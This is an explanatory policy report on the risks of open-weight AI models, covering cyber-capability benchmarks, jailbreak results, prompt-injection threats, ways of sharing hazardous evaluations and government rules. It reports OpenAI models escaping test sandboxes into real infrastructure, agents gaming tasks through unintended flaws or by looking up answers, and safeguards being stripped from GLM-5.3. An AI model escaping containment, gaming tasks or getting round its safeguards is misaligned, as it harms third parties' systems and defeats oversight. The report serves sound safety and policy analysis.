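### Did GLM-5.3 train on a public suite?

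GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can gain from further training. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. In Z.ai's own tests, with two hours of model time per task, GLM-5.2 solved 29 of 869 ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 105. On CyberGym, the score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%.

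Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by giving it practice in controlled environments. In the model card, Z.ai describes the model's hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Both accounts could be true if Z.ai aimed for some improvement and got more than it planned. Neither makes clear how much of the gain came from hacking exercises and how much from getting better at programming and long tasks in general.

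There is no good evidence that Z.ai used a public suite for this training. The model card mentions CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench only as tests, and DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model's specific training data as undisclosed. Z.ai's disclosures suggest that it made many of its own exercises. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the gains to more reinforcement learning and synthetic environments. SiliconANGLE reports that AI agents generated the programming practice environments based on real software projects, and that some exercises took days to complete.

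These accounts don't rule out a public suite, and SiliconANGLE describes practice in programming rather than hacking. Training on CyberGym would probably raise a model's score on it, but so would learning to find bugs in other software, so the test scores can't settle the question either.

GLM-5.3 is therefore evidence that practice can greatly improve hacking ability, but not that free suites made its improvement possible. By contrast, extra hacking practice barely improved gpt-oss. GLM-5.3, the newer model, may have been better able to learn from practice, or Z.ai may have given it more or better exercises.

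Skill at finding software flaws also helps defenders. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects. Someone has to fix those flaws before the public benefits, and attackers can use the same weights to search for others.

### Results that attackers can read

An attacker wants a model that is capable and rarely refuses, and published tests help identify one. Security companies found that GLM-5.2 could compete with leading American models, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it also cost roughly half as much to run. Both a hospital's security team and a criminal could use this information to choose a model.

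Safeguard tests can also reveal how to get past a model's refusals. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight systems for MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. They used 264 prompts covering 11 kinds of harm, then rewrote them using known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. For the three systems with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the increase was about 21 percentage points. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten prompts than to the originals, perhaps because they detected the jailbreaks or failed to interpret them.

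An attacker could learn from this that smaller models may be easier to jailbreak, although three systems are too few to be sure. They could also learn that role-play was among the most effective techniques. MLCommons withholds the exact prompts and each system's detailed results, partly to avoid giving attackers a more precise guide.

Maple and colleagues consider this risk especially serious for open-weight models because nobody can patch them centrally. But an attacker with the weights and some technical skill can remove a model's refusals altogether, so they have little need for a list of jailbreaks. The list is more useful to people who can't modify a model or who reach it through a hosting company.

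A free evaluation suite is also useful for attacking other people's products built on open-weight models. Suppose a travel company uses such a model to read its customers' emails. An attacker can't change the company's copy, but can send it a message with hidden instructions. If a published test shows which instructions work on that model, the attacker could try the same ones on every product that uses it. They could also download the model and refine the attack without being detected. Detailed results on hijacking models this way may therefore help an attacker more than a list of ways around refusals.

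The main argument for publishing results is that defenders also need them and have fewer alternatives. Attackers can download a model and try known techniques on it, while a small company may depend on someone else's test to find out that its model is easy to hijack. The MLCommons benchmark used only known types of jailbreak, so it did not give attackers a new technique.

Results can also show defenders what works. In ExploitGym's main test, the researchers switched off standard protections in the target software, and Claude Mythos Preview completed 157 attacks. When they repeated the successful tasks with the protections on, it completed only 45. GPT-5.5's total fell from 120 to 21. A company that had turned off these protections to make its software faster would have a good reason to turn them back on.

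Refusal results can mislead attackers who don't also look at ability. GLM-5.1 refused only 23 times on ExploitGym, which might make it look attractive, but it completed just four attacks. GPT-5.5 showed high ability when researchers tested it with its filters switched off under an approved research programme, but it made no progress towards an attack with OpenAI's normal filters back on.

Maple and colleagues explain how published results could help attackers, but their discussion of the risk includes no real attack that began this way. Such cases would be hard to identify because an attacker leaves no obvious trace of having read a benchmark report. The lack of an example is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is small.

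### Tests that get out of control

In a hacking test, a model uses tools to try to break into a target. If the sandbox has a weakness, the model may reach systems that belong to other people. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended result of trying to solve the tests.

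This was an accident rather than deliberate misuse, and a private test could have ended the same way. But a free suite lets more people run such tests, including teams with little experience of containing them.

Models often look for easier ways to finish a task. In each ExploitGym task, an agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden code. GPT-5.5 retrieved the code 210 times, but 90 of those times it did not use the flaw the researchers had assigned. Many of these attempts used a nearby flaw that worked better, and a few agents looked for entirely new ways in. All of this happened inside the test environment, but it shows why testers can't assume that a model will attack only the target they give it.

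Xiaomi had a related problem in programming exercises, where its models sometimes looked up published fixes online instead of writing their own. Xiaomi blocked the network connections and used another AI agent to search for remaining ways to cheat. After each round of repairs the agent searched again, and it repeatedly found more weaknesses. Xiaomi continued until the agent could find none.

Good containment reduces the danger, so publishing it with the tasks may make testing safer. ExploitGym runs each agent in a sealed container and blocks outside connections except those needed to install standard software. A small team that downloads this setup will probably be safer than one that designs its own, but it still has to use the setup properly and may not have anyone watching for strange behaviour.

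Some testers may also be tempted to run tests without containment. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios that one leading AI company had dismissed his concerns about the cost of buying undisclosed flaws and suggested that its model could look for new ones on the open internet instead. This would make a test cheaper to build, but it could put the owners of real systems at risk without their consent.

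For now, small teams mostly test open-weight models that are less capable than the internal research model mainly responsible for OpenAI's accident. That gives them some protection, but open-weight models keep improving, so a sandbox that works this year may be inadequate next year.

### Comparing three kinds of suite

A refusal benchmark, a biology question set and an exploit-development environment carry quite different risks. The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each could contribute to harm if its makers published everything.

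| Route to harm | Refusal benchmark, such as StrongREJECT | Biology question set, such as the Virology Capabilities Test | Exploit-development environment, such as ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Low: it contains requests, not instructions | Moderate: it may contain know-how that is hard to find | Low if the flaws are public and fixed, high if they are undisclosed |
| Training a harmful skill | Low: it can help remove refusals, but other methods are easy to find | Low to moderate: a model can learn the answers, but there are few questions | High: it provides tasks, an environment and a scorer |
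| Guiding attackers | Moderate: it shows which safeguards are weak | Low to moderate: it shows which models know most | Moderate: it shows which models can build attacks |
| Accidents during testing | Very low: the model only writes text | Very low: the model only answers questions | High without strong containment |

Someone can use a refusal benchmark to help remove a model's refusals by rewarding the model for complying with the benchmark's requests. OpenAI used that kind of reward to modify gpt-oss. But keeping the benchmark secret would barely slow an attacker, because anyone can write a list of harmful requests and free software such as the Safety Gap Toolkit already removes safeguards. The better reason to hide the benchmark's questions is to keep them out of models' training data.

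The biology set is harder to judge because even a small contribution to a biological attack could do more harm than a large contribution to ordinary hacking. The set's makers would lose little by withholding the answers from the public, since most people don't need them to understand the results.

The evidence of risk is strongest for the exploit-development environment, but it also has considerable value for defenders, who can use it to compare protections and find out which attacks still work. Publishing its sandbox mainly helps people test safely. Publishing hundreds of its tasks with a reliable scorer is riskier because people can also use them to train a model that is better at writing exploits.

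## How can a test be shared without its dangerous parts?

Test makers can ask safer questions, hide the answers, restrict who gets the test, or publish only the results. Each method reveals less to attackers than the one before it, but also leaves outsiders with less to check. Safer questions work well for showing that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Judging a strong model before its weights go public probably requires hidden questions and an independent organisation to run the test.

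### Asking safer questions

WMDP, the benchmark used for the Safety Gap Toolkit's knowledge scores, is a public test meant to measure dangerous knowledge without containing it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and consultants wrote the test, at a cost of more than $200,000.

The WMDP Benchmark divides knowledge into three levels of danger. General facts, such as what mitochondria do in a cell, are harmless. Instructions for making smallpox belong to the most dangerous level. The benchmark's questions come from the middle level, which includes expert virology and the skill of working out how a finished program operates.

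Some questions cover an earlier step towards something dangerous. For example, research on making existing viruses more transmissible is a step towards designing new ones. In chemistry, where questions on a single topic can range from harmless to very sensitive, the question writers stayed close to the boundary between the two. In hacking, they asked about individual parts of a cyberweapon, such as the mechanism that triggers it.

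Experts then looked for questions that revealed too much, and any they flagged were removed immediately. Most of their concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those fields. Lawyers also helped check that the benchmark complied with US export controls. The benchmark had 4,157 questions in an early version and 3,668 in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024).

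To check whether the public questions measure the right thing, Li and colleagues compared them with 122 rejected biology questions, which they kept private because they were sensitive. Two open-weight models each scored about the same on both sets. The researchers then trained both models to remove their knowledge of hazardous biology. Scores on the public questions fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, and scores on the private questions fell to a similar level.

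This is decent evidence that a model's public score predicts how it would do on more sensitive questions of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about real danger, because the check covered only two models and both question sets were multiple-choice. Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative than a high one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) says more broadly that no biological evaluation measures biological risk directly.

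WMDP is also too easy for the best models. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI's o1, which is now about two years old, scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts. The benchmark is still useful for testing small models and for checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a model.

Outsiders can check almost everything about a test like this. They can read the questions, dispute the answers and run the test on any model they can download. But WMDP restricts access to the collection of scientific papers that researchers need to train a model to forget hazardous biology. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which helped create WMDP, and SecureBio ask anyone who wants the collection to give their name, affiliations and collaborators, and to agree not to pass it on. The papers come from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so the restriction mainly protects the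 experts' selection, which would save a lot of time for someone looking for dangerous biology.

### Hiding the answers

Sometimes a question is safe to publish but its answer is not. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions with scrambled answers that people can check but can't read.

The method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. There is no practical way to recover the text from a good hash. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them.

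A hashmark is a benchmark with hashed answers. Making one takes four steps:

1. Several experts write questions with short answers. They hash each answer together with its question, then send the questions and hashes to an organiser.
2. The organiser sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they feel confident about and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The organiser keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match. Matching hashes show that the experts agree, so the organiser never needs to see the answer.
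4. The organiser publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

A tester asks the model a question, hashes the question and the model's reply together, and compares the result with the published hash. If the two match, the model answered correctly. Including the question in the hash stops attackers from using one precomputed table of hashed words to look up every answer.

The model's reply has to match the hashed answer exactly. If the experts hashed "aubergine", a model that replied "eggplant" or "aubergines" would get no credit. Hashing therefore suits questions with one standard answer, such as the name of a chemical. It doesn't work for long plans or explanations of why an experiment failed, which are often what evaluators most want to test.

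The answer also has to be hard to guess, because an attacker can keep hashing guesses until one matches. Test makers can choose a slow hash function to make this take longer. The table shows how long it would take to try every possible answer.

| Type of answer | Possible answers | One second per guess | One minute per guess | One second per guess on 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 seconds | 4 minutes | 1 second |
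| One word from a list of 50,000 | 50,000 | About 14 hours | About 35 days | 50 seconds |
| Two words from the same list | 2.5 billion | About 79 years | About 4,750 years | About 29 days |

On average, an attacker would need about half the time it would take to try every possible answer. Hashing would give almost no protection to four-option questions like WMDP's. A two-word answer looks safe against an attacker with one processor, but not against one who can rent a thousand for a month.

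Bricman suggests a setting that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. This also slows honest testers, who would need nearly 17 hours to mark 1,000 replies on one core. But slow marking makes the test less useful for training a model, as does giving no credit for almost correct answers.

Attackers can also use a language model to choose their guesses. A model that usually gets a question wrong may still include the right answer among its 100 best guesses, and checking all 100 against the hash at one second each takes less than two minutes. Bricman argues that such a model already contained some of the knowledge. That is partly true, but the attacker also learns from the hash which guess is correct, and may have had no other way to find out.

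Even if the answers stay secret, the questions can do some harm by revealing which topics experts worry about. Bricman cites a report that al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly warned how easy such weapons were to make. Adding many unimportant questions as decoys might help, but it makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10 of 100 questions matter, a model that scores 90 could in theory have missed all ten, and a model that scores 10 could have got all ten right.

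An outsider can read a hashmark's questions and rerun the test, but can't tell whether the answer the experts agreed on is correct. A company could also lie about its model's score, but if the model is open-weight, anyone can catch the lie by running the test.

### Restricting who gets the test

A test maker can also publish some questions and keep the rest private, as MLCommons does with AILuminate, its general safety benchmark. Maple and colleagues report that AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. The practice set shows outsiders what the test is like. A much better score on the practice set than on the official set would suggest contamination.

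The Virology Capabilities Test has stricter limits because its questions contain practical know-how. Virologists submitted more than 500 questions, of which 322 are in the test, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. SecureBio left out a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous, so even people with access don't see the most dangerous material.

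The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped fund the test. According to its *Latest from the FMF*, the test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on the biological risks of AI. Everyone else can see a sample question and the scores, which SecureBio publishes on a dashboard covering models from nine companies. They can follow how models improve, but they can't check the questions behind the scores.

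The Forum also funded a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Its developer, Nemesys Insights, planned to release the set only after a review of whether its information could be dangerous.

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), another restricted test, contains 263 risky "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. A skill might offer to tidy up a user's files but also copy their passwords. The researchers gave agents in a sandbox ordinary tasks that involved these skills, to see whether the agents would notice the danger. Even the safest combinations of model and software took unsafe actions about 17% of the time.

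The collection contains working malicious code, so Liu and colleagues limit access to safety research and defensive testing. Users must agree to three conditions:

- They won't use the skills against real people, working systems or other companies' services.
- They won't pass on the raw data.
- They won't try to identify the people who published the skills.

The testing software, the list of risk types and the overall results are public. The paper's abstract describes the data as publicly available too, which seems to contradict these terms.

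All the skills came from public marketplaces, where the researchers had to search through nearly 176,000 to find them. As with the biology papers, the restriction mostly keeps others from getting the selection without doing the search themselves.

Access terms like these depend on trust. Someone who signs them can still leak the test, and nobody can recall it afterwards. A leak becomes more likely as more people receive the test, so restricted access suits material that would do moderate harm if it leaked. For more harmful material, sharing only the results is safer.

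### Publishing only the results

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological evaluations proposes three tiers for deciding how widely to share information about a test.

| Tier | Who receives the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The purpose and general method, the models tested, harmless sample tasks, the main findings and the limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and results, and how testers improved the model's performance |
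| 3 | Those who need to deal with the risk, such as the model's developer | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private test sets |

The results can change the tier. For example, testers should normally publish their main findings, but not a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat. Some experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish more when they claim that a model *can't* do something dangerous. That makes sense for open-weight models, since nobody can undo the release if the claim is wrong.

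Other parts of the scheme fit open-weight models less well. The Forum suggests that testers could share details of a model's weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. But old copies of an open-weight model keep the weakness, which may be just as easy to exploit a year later.

The Forum also favours naming models that are already public, so that outside experts can help with any problems. But it opposes linking a particular model to a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. If a published open-weight model has such a weakness, testers can't follow both recommendations.

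The experts disagreed about whether testers should publish how they improved a model's performance. Many wanted this to be public, but the Forum put it in the second tier, so outsiders may not learn enough about a worst-case test to judge how hard the testers tried. The scheme also reflects the views of the Forum's member companies, which may prefer to disclose less about their own models.

A company could follow these tiers and still publish a vague report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, more precise than the tiers, for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. A report should state how many questions the test had, which safeguards were on, how well human experts did and how long the developer had to interpret the results before release. It gets full, half or no credit for each criterion.

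Developers following STREAM should share at least one sample question and answer, but they can black out the dangerous parts. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example about modifying a pathogen. They hide the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but state how long the missing passages are and that the question is slightly harder than average for the test. A reader can tell what kind of work the question involves without learning how to do it.

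Under the standard, developers should also state what scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. OpenAI didn't give METR this information when METR reviewed the gpt-oss study. If such a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can still get full credit by showing it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that body in the report.

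A report with a high STREAM score gives readers enough information to judge the tests, but the tests may still be poor and the model may still be dangerous. The first version of STREAM doesn't fully cover trials with human participants or exercises in which experts try to get harmful help from a model.

MLCommons had to make similar choices about its jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They considered how severe and widespread the harm might be, and whether attackers lacked information or materials.

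MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each of the eight systems and a figure for how much the jailbreaks weakened it. It publishes results for each type of harm and each type of jailbreak only as averages across all the systems. It also publishes its marking rules and the error rate of its automated judges, but withholds the rewritten prompts, the attack software and the judges' exact settings. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the withheld material under controlled conditions, and one of MLCommons' member organisations has reviewed the attack software.

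MLCommons keeps some of the results private because they aren't accurate enough. The benchmark has only 24 original prompts for each type of harm, and its judges make more errors than MLCommons considers acceptable. MLCommons won't publish a system's results on individual types of harm until it can give a proper margin of error.

Even then, it expects to publish only averages for weapons that could kill large numbers of people. For child sexual exploitation, it plans to publish results for individual systems, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that deal with such abuse. This approach is sensible because it bases each decision on who would gain most from the result.

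### What secrecy costs

Restricted tests may not reach the developers who most need them. A start-up that releases a modified open-weight model may have no safety team, and so might not qualify for the Virology Capabilities Test. A larger company like DeepSeek, which had published no biological evaluations when Ho and Berg looked in 2025, could use a restricted test to measure its model's danger, but could also train the model to do well on it. If the gatekeeper refused access for that reason, the company would be left with public benchmarks, many of which are too easy to reveal much about a strong model.

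The gatekeeper may distrust a foreign developer's government as well as the company. Testers in different countries can still share methods without sharing questions. NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, have started a working group for biological evaluators from China, the European Union, the UK and the US. According to NTI, these evaluators have had little technical contact, and differences in their methods can make results for the same model look inconsistent. With a shared method, a Chinese institute could write its own hidden questions and get results that an American institute could interpret.

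Secret tests are also harder to correct. Xiaomi found faults in CyberGym's scorer because CyberGym is public, whereas only a small group can find such mistakes in a hidden test. SecureBio noticed a few virology questions on which AI models' answers consistently differed from the experts', and outsiders can't investigate which answers were right. As models become more accurate than the people who write the questions, such differences will probably become more common.

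### Letting an independent body run hidden tests

Developers could reduce these problems by sending their weights to a trusted organisation before release. The organisation would run hidden tests on its own computers and return the scores. It could also run worst-case tests on a modified copy. The developer would never see the questions, so the organisation could test a model from a company it didn't trust.

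Parts of this arrangement already exist. SecureBio has run its own tests on two unreleased versions of a model. Its rules don't allow developers to remove results because they are unfavourable, though SecureBio can withhold hazardous details. It also has a contract with CAISI to develop biological evaluations and belongs to a group that the European Commission has chosen for similar work (SecureBio, 2026).

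An open-weight developer gives up less by handing over its weights than a closed one does, since it plans to publish them anyway. But if the weights leaked before release, the developer could no longer decide to withhold the model. Testing also takes time, and judging by CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, a developer might have to submit a model about a month before its planned release.

Hidden questions don't completely prevent cheating. A developer could submit 20 slightly different versions of a model and publish the one with the most reassuring score. The testing body should therefore limit the number of attempts and report how many each developer made. A developer could also submit one model and release another, so the body could publish a hash of the files it tested. Anyone who downloaded the model could then check that their copy had the same hash.

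The public would still have to trust the tests. The testing body could let outside experts inspect a random sample of the questions, report its methods to the STREAM standard, and publish old questions once they were neither useful nor dangerous. A Chinese company may still not want to send an unreleased model to an American institute, or an American company to a Chinese one. Several bodies in different countries, each with its own hidden questions, would give developers a choice and let the bodies check one another's results.

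## What do governments require of open-weight developers?

Governments require very little of a developer when it publishes a model. The United States, the European Union and China have no published rule that requires a developer to pass a government safety test before releasing weights. The EU comes closest. It requires developers of the largest models to test them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that don't.

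| Rules | Who they cover | What they require | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal review | Closed American models with top hacking ability, according to press reports | Nothing compulsory; developers may offer a model for testing | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | None in the order |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports | Since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
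| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | Similar, with faster incident reports | From January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, with testing only for those posing "systemic risk" | Model evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
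| China, generative AI rules | Services offered to the public in mainland China | A security assessment and a filing for many services | Before the service opens | Warnings, orders to correct problems, or suspension |

### The voluntary federal review

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the benchmarking behind those decisions is classified, so a developer can't run the tests itself to find out whether its model is covered.

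A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes wording that limits officials' access to up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to those partners. The public might get it some time after that. News reports often describe the access more broadly, as lasting up to 30 days before release.

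The benchmarking covers only hacking ability, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but unusually helpful with biological weapons would not qualify on that basis.

Developers may decline the review, and the order includes a clause, quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, that says it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Companies still feel some pressure to take part. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought skipping the review was risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns after the release. OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials finished the details.

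### What companies heard on August 4

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the review. They met the deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them. On August 4, officials went through the framework with staff from leading AI companies.

Accounts of the meeting agree that the review excludes American open-weight models, but they differ on whether the exemption depends on the developer's country. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cited two sources who said the administration would not safety-test open-weight models, and did not mention the developers' countries. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same from three people,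 also without distinguishing by country. However, Ramkumar described an exemption for open models made by US companies, as did Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

This disagreement may matter less than it seems. Ramkumar also reported that the review applies only to closed American models. If so, Chinese open-weight models are outside it too, however the exemption is worded. The review is voluntary, so it could not have compelled Moonshot or Z.ai to hand over a model anyway.

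It is also unclear how long the exemption will last. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency on the American coverage, adds that open-weight models exempt at first might face review later if their abilities jumped. An American company planning a much stronger open-weight model for next year therefore can't be sure it will be exempt.

For now, the exemption depends on how a company releases a model, even though the order's benchmarking measures what the model can do. OpenAI could submit a closed model for review and publish the weights of a different one without review. The exemption is part of a wider debate about whether open-weight developers should have to submit to testing.

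The government still tests open-weight models despite the exemption, although the Reuters headline might suggest otherwise. CAISI published its results for GLM-5.3 more than six weeks after the meeting. Because CAISI usually works from weights that are already public, the developer doesn't have to submit anything, wait for the results or respond to them.

### The unpublished text

The framework is still secret, so nobody outside the government and the companies involved can settle these questions. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the text on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its motion (Protect Democracy, 2026) identifies the June order as Executive Order 14409. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) objects that the government has not disclosed which companies are taking part or what legal authority the review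 rests on.

The two sides reached an agreement about the records in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list that officials supplied on October 30, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

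Officials withheld that document under three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. These protect classified information, material that another law keeps secret, and privileged government communications such as internal deliberations. Some secrecy about the test questions is reasonable, but it's harder to see why the public can't know which types of model the review covers.

### What the House report found and proposed

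Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated companies that use open-weight models. They began in April 2026 by writing to companies including Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. The committees' two Republican chairmen released the results on November 20, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

The safety findings centre on GLM-5.3. In the foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen repeat CAISI's rating of the model's hacking ability. They also cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from five months earlier.

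The report also covers the removal of GLM-5.3's safeguards, which cut refusals from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% at an estimated cost of $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had millions of dollars to spend, mostly on adding skills, but a criminal who just wants a strong model to cooperate may not need that much money.

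The committees also cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An ordinary programming benchmark would probably miss this, because its tasks rarely mention politics.

The chairmen go further than the evidence when they write that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds" in areas such as hacking. The five-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview fits the lag that UK AISI had already measured. The stronger reason for concern is that models with this level of skill are now available without safeguards, whatever the lag.

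The foreword also mentions breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports the chairmen cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The reports are evidence of real misuse, but they don't show how much more the attacker could do with the model than without it.

The committees found that Chinese models are already part of many American products. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees that most could be replaced almost immediately, but one built into a larger system might take up to six months.

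It can be hard to tell that a product contains such a model. Anysphere built Composer 2, its main in-house model, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them:

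- an American open-weight AI programme
- a standard for recording where a model came from
- an "AI bill of materials", which is an ingredients list for the AI in a product
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models

Bot Mutiny adds that the federal ban would also cover government systems and allow a narrow set of waivers. None of these measures would require a developer to test a model before publishing it. They mostly apply to buyers and government agencies, which Congress can regulate much more easily than it can regulate a company in Beijing. They are also only proposals, and would bind no one unless the federal government adopted them.

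Congress is separately considering legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Where export controls can reach

Export controls are the strongest power the US government has used over AI models so far. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A developer can't switch off a model once it has published the weights.

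Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. One problem is that the main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations, generally don't apply to published software, meaning software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. Someone who emails a copy of a public model abroad therefore doesn't normally need a licence.

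The Commerce Department followed the same principle when it first tried to control model weights. A rule it issued in January 2025 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but not published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule.

Officials have more power before publication. They might be able to stop an American developer from releasing weights, but the developer could argue that publication takes the file outside the rules and that the Constitution protects it as speech. The regulations already make a narrow exception for files that are ready for a 3D printer to make a gun, which remain covered even after someone posts them online. The department could try to write a similar exception for dangerous model weights, but it would probably have to defend it in court.

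None of this would stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it had trained in China. The US government can make such models more expensive to build by restricting the sale of advanced chips. It can also put a company on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Z.ai is already on that list, but the listing did not prevent it from training GLM-5.3 and doesn't forbid Americans to download the model.

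Restricting use at home is simpler. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an American approach that combines government purchasing bans, technical defences and support for domestic models. These measures can reduce how much American organisations depend on Chinese models, but none of them affects a criminal who has downloaded a copy.

### California, New York and Illinois

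State laws impose firmer duties than the federal review, and publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt a developer from them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including later fine-tuning by the same developer. Publishing weights clearly fits the statute's definition of deploying a model, which is making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

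Every frontier developer must post a short report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, have several further duties:

- They must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them, and then follow it.
- They must publish a summary of those tests for each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part.
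- They must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model might, for example, give expert-level help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

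Under the law, a developer can leave out the risk from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than an AI model, such as a textbook. A developer therefore can't use the marginal-risk argument to exclude the risk from instructions that are available only from a rival's open-weight model.

The statute doesn't require any particular test, set a passing score or give the state power to block a release. A company could comply by publishing a framework with little worst-case testing and following it. But if it promised to test a fine-tuned copy before publishing weights and didn't, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

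The incident rules work less well for open-weight models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. One type of incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, but nobody needs authorisation to access public weights. Developers would still have to report catastrophic harm, but smaller attacks using a published model may never become reportable, and the developer often wouldn't know about them.

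The law also doesn't cover most people who modify an open-weight model. A person counts as a frontier developer only if they use more than 10²⁶ calculations themselves, and removing a model's refusals takes far fewer.

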